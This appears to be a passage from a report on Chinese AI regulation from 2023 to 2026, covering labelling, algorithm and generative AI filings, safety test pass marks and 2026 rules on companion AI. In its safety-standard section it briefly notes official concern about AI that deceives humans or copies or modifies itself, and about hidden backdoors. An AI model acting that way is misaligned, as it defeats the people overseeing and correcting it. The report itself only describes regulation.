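Article 13 requires app stores to help with enforcement. They must check the security assessments and filings of deep synthesis apps, and warn, suspend or remove those that break the rules. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. In the part of its notice reproduced by Han Kun Law Offices, the company told developers that deep synthesis technology needed permits to operate in China, including one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and directed them to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The Provisions require a filing with the CAC but do not create any permit from that ministry. The company may have meant the licence that commercial websites already needed under the 2000 regulation, but developers who received the notice would have had little reason to think that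 the Provisions required only a filing.

The Provisions set no fines of their own. Article 22 refers officials to other laws and regulations and calls for heavier punishment where the consequences are serious. Under Article 21, the authorities can order a company whose service poses a relatively large security risk to suspend updates, new registrations or related services. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* records ten enforcement cases that the CAC published in September 2025 and lists the deep synthesis assessment requirement among their subjects.

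### Two kinds of label

Article 16 requires a provider to use technical means to mark all content that people generate or edit with its service. The mark must not interfere with use, and the provider must keep logs. Sheehan describes the mark as a digital watermark and notes that a technical standard clarified the labelling requirements in 2023.

Article 17 requires a conspicuous label that tells the public the content is synthetic, but only where a service might confuse or mislead people. It lists five kinds of service:

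- dialogue or writing tools that imitate a real person
- synthetic or imitated voices, and editing that significantly changes a person's vocal identity
- generated or swapped faces, and manipulated expressions or poses
- realistic immersive scenes
- any other service that generates content or significantly alters it

The last item covers almost everything, so whether a provider must label content usually depends on whether the content might mislead someone. The provider has to judge that first, and the rules give no test for it. Services outside the list must let users add a conspicuous label and tell them that the option exists.

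Article 18 forbids anyone to use technical means to remove, alter or hide either kind of label. But these duties to add labels fall only on the original provider, and content often leaves the service that made it. The Recommendation Provisions partly fill this gap by placing a labelling duty on platforms.

The CAC later returned to labelling in separate measures. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), these require visible or embedded identifiers on AI-generated text, images, audio and video from September 2025. The measures keep the distinction between Articles 16 and 17, since embedded identifiers let software recognise the content and visible ones inform the person looking at it.

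On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three services for failing to label synthetic content properly. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) names them as Jianying (the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut), the app Cat Box and the website Instant Dream AI. On the CAC's instructions, the local cyberspace office summoned the companies, ordered corrections, issued warnings and demanded strict punishment of the people responsible. The report mentions no fine. It cites the Cybersecurity Law, the 2025 labelling measures and the Interim Measures, whose labelling clause refers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. It does not name the Provisions, though its list of laws is not exhaustive. Officials seem to prefer the newer rules even when the underlying duty dates from 2023.

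A wider campaign against AI misuse began the same month. In July, *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026) reported that the first phase had removed more than 14,000 AI products. The targets included faulty labelling, unregistered models, weak security reviews and poor content filters, so the total is a poor measure of action against faulty labelling. Huawei's app store introduced special checks on the registration and labelling of generative AI services, similar to those described in Article 13. Xinhua reported on the campaign again in September, and the offenders included accounts that used face- and voice-swapping to impersonate public figures.

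### The public lists

The CAC published its first list of deep synthesis filings on 20 June 2023. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) refers to 41 "providers", but Zhang counts 41 algorithms. Zhang's description fits the list better because iFlytek had at least two algorithms on it. The list also included a customer service system from Meituan, a video generator from Kuaishou, and Baidu's large language model PLATO. So large language models were entering the registry as deep synthesis before the Interim Measures took effect.

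Reports in English often describe later batches as approvals. Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* uses the word for the August 2024 batch, which included foreign companies such as HP. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* says the September 2023 batch authorised Chinese companies to offer chatbots to the public. Both descriptions are formally wrong, because Article 19 only requires a filing. The term "deepfake algorithms" is also misleading, because the lists include customer service bots.

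The most useful count comes from *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, for which an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China gathered all the CAC's published records into one spreadsheet. It contains 3,234 deep synthesis entries up to April 2025 and another 505 from the separate generative AI service filing, making 3,739 in all. These list 2,353 company names, or perhaps 2,000 companies once subsidiaries are grouped with their parents. Alibaba and its affiliates have 66 entries, including a chatbot for customers of its shopping site Tmall, a tool that writes minutes of video calls and an algorithm that generates dance videos. DeepSeek, whose model had surprised the world a few months earlier, has three entries.

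Trivium calls its findings preliminary. It expects a few duplicates because of the way the CAC registers algorithms, and small errors because it verified only samples of some of the data. The analyst asked DeepSeek to assign each entry to one industry and then checked 500 of the results, so the sector figures are rougher than the total. Multimedia tools and general-purpose AI together make up just over half of all entries, well ahead of education (222) and health (203).

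Trivium also uses the registry to look for advanced developers. It treats the 1,104 entries for business tools as more likely to be sophisticated because it reasons that a company selling access to its technology probably built it. The split between these and other entries appears to follow the line between technical supporters and providers. It works as a first filter, but a company can also sell access to a model it only lightly adapted. Trivium itself suspects that most of the 971 entries described as "large models" are slightly adjusted copies of DeepSeek's, Alibaba's or Meta's models, so the lists are better evidence of how many companies have filed than of how many can build a model.

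The CAC has published nine more batches since Trivium's count, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, which shows 19 in total, the latest dated 30 October 2026. If the nine were about as large as the first ten, which averaged some 320 entries, the total would now be roughly 6,100, though this is an unofficial estimate. For comparison, the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 completed generative AI service filings by the end of that October.

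On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China closed the algorithm filing system it had opened in 2022. A single new system now takes filings for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchains, and the public can search it.

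## How the generative AI measures reused the earlier rules, 2023 to 2026

The CAC published a draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023, three months after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect. Those Provisions already covered chatbots, but the agencies had signed them five days before ChatGPT came out. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, explains that CAC officials thought the Provisions were not enough because a label that warns viewers about a deepfake is less help with text from a general-purpose chatbot. The Provisions also covered only services provided over the internet, so they did not apply to a model that ran offline.

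The CAC issued the draft alone, but it issued the final text on 10 July with six other bodies, including the ministries of education and of science and technology. The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August.

### From the April draft to the July text

Article 6 of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), applied two earlier sets of rules to generative AI. It required any company to submit a security assessment to the CAC under the 2018 Assessment Provisions before offering generative AI to the public, and to file its algorithm under the Recommendation Provisions.

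The final version, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces in English, moves these duties to Article 17 and applies them only to services with public-opinion attributes. It still cites the Recommendation Provisions, but for the assessment it cites only "relevant state provisions" instead of naming the 2018 rule. It also no longer names the CAC as the recipient or sets a pre-launch deadline.

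The public-opinion condition narrowed the rules, since the draft had covered every public service. *Full steam ahead* (2023), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Slaughter and May, instead describes the condition as a tightening. The change may have made little practical difference, because officials read the condition broadly enough to cover nearly any public chatbot.

The vaguer reference to "state provisions" probably mattered more. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, another law firm's guide, gives two readings of the phrase. It could still mean only the 2018 Assessment Provisions, or it could also cover any other state rule that requires a similar assessment. The wider reading would let the CAC add requirements without amending the Measures, which is roughly what happened.

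The final text is otherwise easier on companies. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan called an unsolved technical problem for language models. The final text instead requires "effective measures" to improve accuracy. It also drops the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced prohibited content, and its fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can issue warnings and order corrections, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious (Article 21).

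### What the Measures took over and what they added

| Interim Measures | Earlier rule | What carries over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 17, on assessment | 2018 Assessment Provisions (not named) | The public-opinion test and the security assessment |
| Article 17, on filing | Recommendation Provisions (named) | Filing, updating and cancelling an entry in the algorithm registry |
| Article 12 | Deep Synthesis Provisions (named) | Labels on generated images, video and other content |
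| Article 19 | Recommendation Provisions, Article 28 (not named) | Technical and data support during official inspections |

Articles 12 and 17 have hardly any content of their own. The Recommendation Provisions specify what a provider must file and set a deadline of ten working days after launch. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)* nevertheless tells companies to finish the algorithm filing before they enter the market. The final text does not require this, but the big app stores had started checking generative AI apps for filings before listing them, so a company that waited until after launch to file might have been unable to list its app.

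Most of the new material concerns how companies build a model. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced training data and base models, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. It covers both pre-training and later tuning, so it applies to the unannotated text that the Deep Synthesis Provisions left out of their definition of training data. Article 8 regulates annotation, in which people label examples for a model to learn from. Providers must write clear annotation rules, train annotators and spot-check their work.

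Article 9 of the measures makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content, a term the 2019 content ecosystem provisions had used for people and organisations that make or post material. A platform could previously argue that it only carried what users wrote, but a chatbot's provider is now responsible for its text much as an author would be. Under Article 22, providers also include companies that offer a model through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). Many of them would have been technical supporters under the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

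Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank that builds a chatbot for its own staff has none of these duties until it opens the chatbot to customers.

### A second filing procedure

Article 17 refers to one filing, but companies soon had to complete two. The clearest account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk. It draws on official documents, Chinese legal commentary and interviews with lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

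The ordinary algorithm filing still exists, and the CAC's form lists generative and deep synthesis algorithms as the same type. According to Zhong Lun, a company first submits its own details, which the CAC approves manually, then details of the algorithm, and finally details of its products. The self-assessment report must cover the algorithm's workflow, data, model, intervention strategies and risks, and how the company controls those risks. A provider also describes how it governs content, marks generated material and debunks rumours. The process officially takes 30 working days, but Zhong Lun has seen it take more than two months because of revisions. Even so, Bit Wise's sources considered this filing relatively easy and largely a formality.

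The CAC then asks providers of public generative AI to complete a generative AI service filing, which lawyers usually call large model filing. A company submits its self-assessment, user agreement, annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can try the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company retunes the model and resubmits it, sometimes several times.

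This procedure seems to have grown out of the security assessment more than the registry. In 2023 lawyers called it "Security Assessment 2.0". Version 1.0 was the 2018 assessment, which the police mainly handled, usually within a month. Version 2.0 went to the CAC, and Zhong Lun reports that it normally ran to more than a hundred pages. The firm also said that version 2.0 lacked a clear basis in the final text, because the CAC had removed the draft article that came closest to providing one.

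Lawyers have since begun to describe the law as it is applied in practice. In April 2026 Han Kun Law Offices summarised the Interim Measures as requiring a security assessment and a "generative AI service filing or registration", although the only filing Article 17 mentions is still the algorithm filing.

### What a model has to pass

According to Sheehan, companies and regulators decided informally whether a model was safe enough until a standards body published a draft of specific tests in October 2023. The national cybersecurity standards committee issued the final technical document on 29 February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces a translation. Under the document, content passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include subversion, separatism, pornography, discrimination, copyright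 infringement and, for sensitive uses such as medicine, inaccuracy.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions that probe the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
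| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The company has to check the answers by hand, with keywords and with a classification model (software that sorts content into categories). Before that, it must reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy".

Under the requirement in the last row of the table, a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a general chatbot has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

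The document also calls for the company's own tools to include at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. It uses "should" for these totals and "shall" for the pass marks, and under its own rules a missed "should" does not affect the overall result.

One paragraph tells providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy or modify itself, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. None of the pass marks specifically measures these dangers.

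A national standard replaced the earlier document on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from a US research centre, shows that the standard explicitly supports filing and registration. The standard keeps the 90% pass mark for answers in its main text, but moves the keyword and question totals, and the 96% and 98% marks for training data, to an appendix of reference methods. The main text also adds rules for models that run on a user's device and checks for hidden backdoors, and omits the paragraph on deception and self-copying. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

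### Two firms, two routes

Suppose a firm trains its own chatbot for the public. It screens each source of training data, writes rules for its annotators and makes an algorithm filing. It then tests samples of the training data and the model's answers. At the minimum sample sizes in the 2024 document, no more than 160 of 4,000 pieces of training data and 100 of 1,000 answers can be bad. The model must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. The firm then submits its papers, gives officials a test account and revises the model until they accept it. Finally, the CAC adds the service to its national list.

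A second firm builds a travel assistant that sends each user's question to the first firm's model through an API. The second firm can use the lighter procedure, generative AI registration, which the local cyberspace office handles. Zhong Lun advises that a firm using a supplier's technology must still make its own algorithm filing, even if the supplier has filed. The travel firm also remains a provider under the Interim Measures, so it must label content and is responsible for what the assistant writes.

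Only an application that directly calls a model already on the filed list can register. The travel firm could not use this route if it chose a foreign model that nobody had filed in China. The 2024 document was stricter, requiring any service built on another company's base model to use a filed one. The 2025 standard's requirements for models no longer include that rule, but the registration procedure still gives small developers an incentive to use a filed model. It is less clear how the rules treat a firm that downloads a filed model and retrains it, since the firm no longer calls the original directly.

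A notice that the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 20 November 2026 requires both kinds of service to display the name of the model they use, with a filing number or a "launch number" (上线编号).

### Registration or licence?

Bit Wise's article starts from a disagreement between two specialists. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators were treating registration "more like a licensing regime", because they did not accept a registration until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security.

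Bit Wise describes two procedures, one close to a formality and one that tests the model directly. This distinction explains much of the confusion but does not fully reconcile the two accounts. Zhang describes assessments lodged with local offices, which does not sound much like the national algorithm registry. Zhang may be describing the 2018 assessment, or the provincial stage of the generative AI service filing as some firms experienced it.

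Zhang has the stronger legal argument, because Article 23 of the Interim Measures requires a permit only where a statute or State Council regulation already demands one, and Article 17 creates a filing requirement. But the evidence from practice favours Sheehan, because officials can hold back a service whose papers are complete if they dislike how the model answers. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, since a company can always adjust its model and try again. But a company that keeps having to try again cannot launch, so its position is little different from having failed.

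The evidence has limits. Bit Wise spoke to several unnamed lawyers between April and June 2024. They disagreed about whether companies or the CAC start the process, and about whether provincial offices test models or only forward the papers. Some said the CAC had outsourced the testing, but Bit Wise could not find out to whom. Sheehan commented on a draft of the article, so it is not a fully independent check on his view.

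The CAC also publishes only successful filings, so the rate of rejection or delay is unknown. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the process. The rest had not necessarily failed, because 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

The procedure may have become easier since. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering full review only for riskier models. In August 2024, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen promised to streamline the filing and cut companies' costs. The registration route is consistent with that promise, but there are no comparable interviews from 2025 or 2026 to show whether officials now test models less strictly.

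### The totals

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had recorded 190 generative AI service filings by August 2024. The CAC reported that the total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, and that local offices had registered another 955 applications.

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. In September and October 2026 the CAC added 133 filings, and local offices added 224 registrations. Subtracting these from the totals gives about 1,112 filings and 731 registrations at the end of August, so the two-month increases were 12% and 31%. This suggests that more of the new services are applications built on an existing model, though the figures do not measure how many people use them. The new filings included three services that run on mobile phones, a kind of product that the Deep Synthesis Provisions might have missed.

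### The 2026 rule on human-like AI

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on virtual companions and other AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. The measures took effect on 15 July. Customer service bots, work assistants and similar tools are exempt if they do not involve such interaction.

These measures keep the filing but replace the public-opinion test for the security assessment. Under Article 22, in the text from the Cyberspace Administration of China, a provider must assess its service when it launches it or adds human-like functions, when new technology changes it significantly, or when a risk to national security or the public interest appears. It must also do so when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The list closely follows the 2018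 Assessment Provisions, but sets numerical thresholds where the older rule referred only to a marked growth in users. The provider sends the report to the provincial cyberspace office. The report covers, among other things, how the service handles users in crisis, how long people use it and how old they are.

Article 26 requires providers to file their algorithms under the Recommendation Provisions and adds a yearly check of the filed material. It does not repeat the public-opinion condition, so it could mean that every provider must file. But the Recommendation Provisions contain that condition, so it could still apply. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) takes this narrower view and advises providers to update their filing where the Recommendation Provisions already require one.

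App stores must check the assessment and filing before they list a companion app (Article 25), much as they do under the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 30 sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases and for providers that refuse to correct a violation, restoring a penalty that the CAC had dropped from the 2023 draft. If a violation harms someone's life or health, the fine can reach 200,000 yuan.

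The measures do not mention the generative AI service filing. But the CAC's November notice includes one human-like interactive service among the 133 new filings, so at least one such service has also gone through that procedure.
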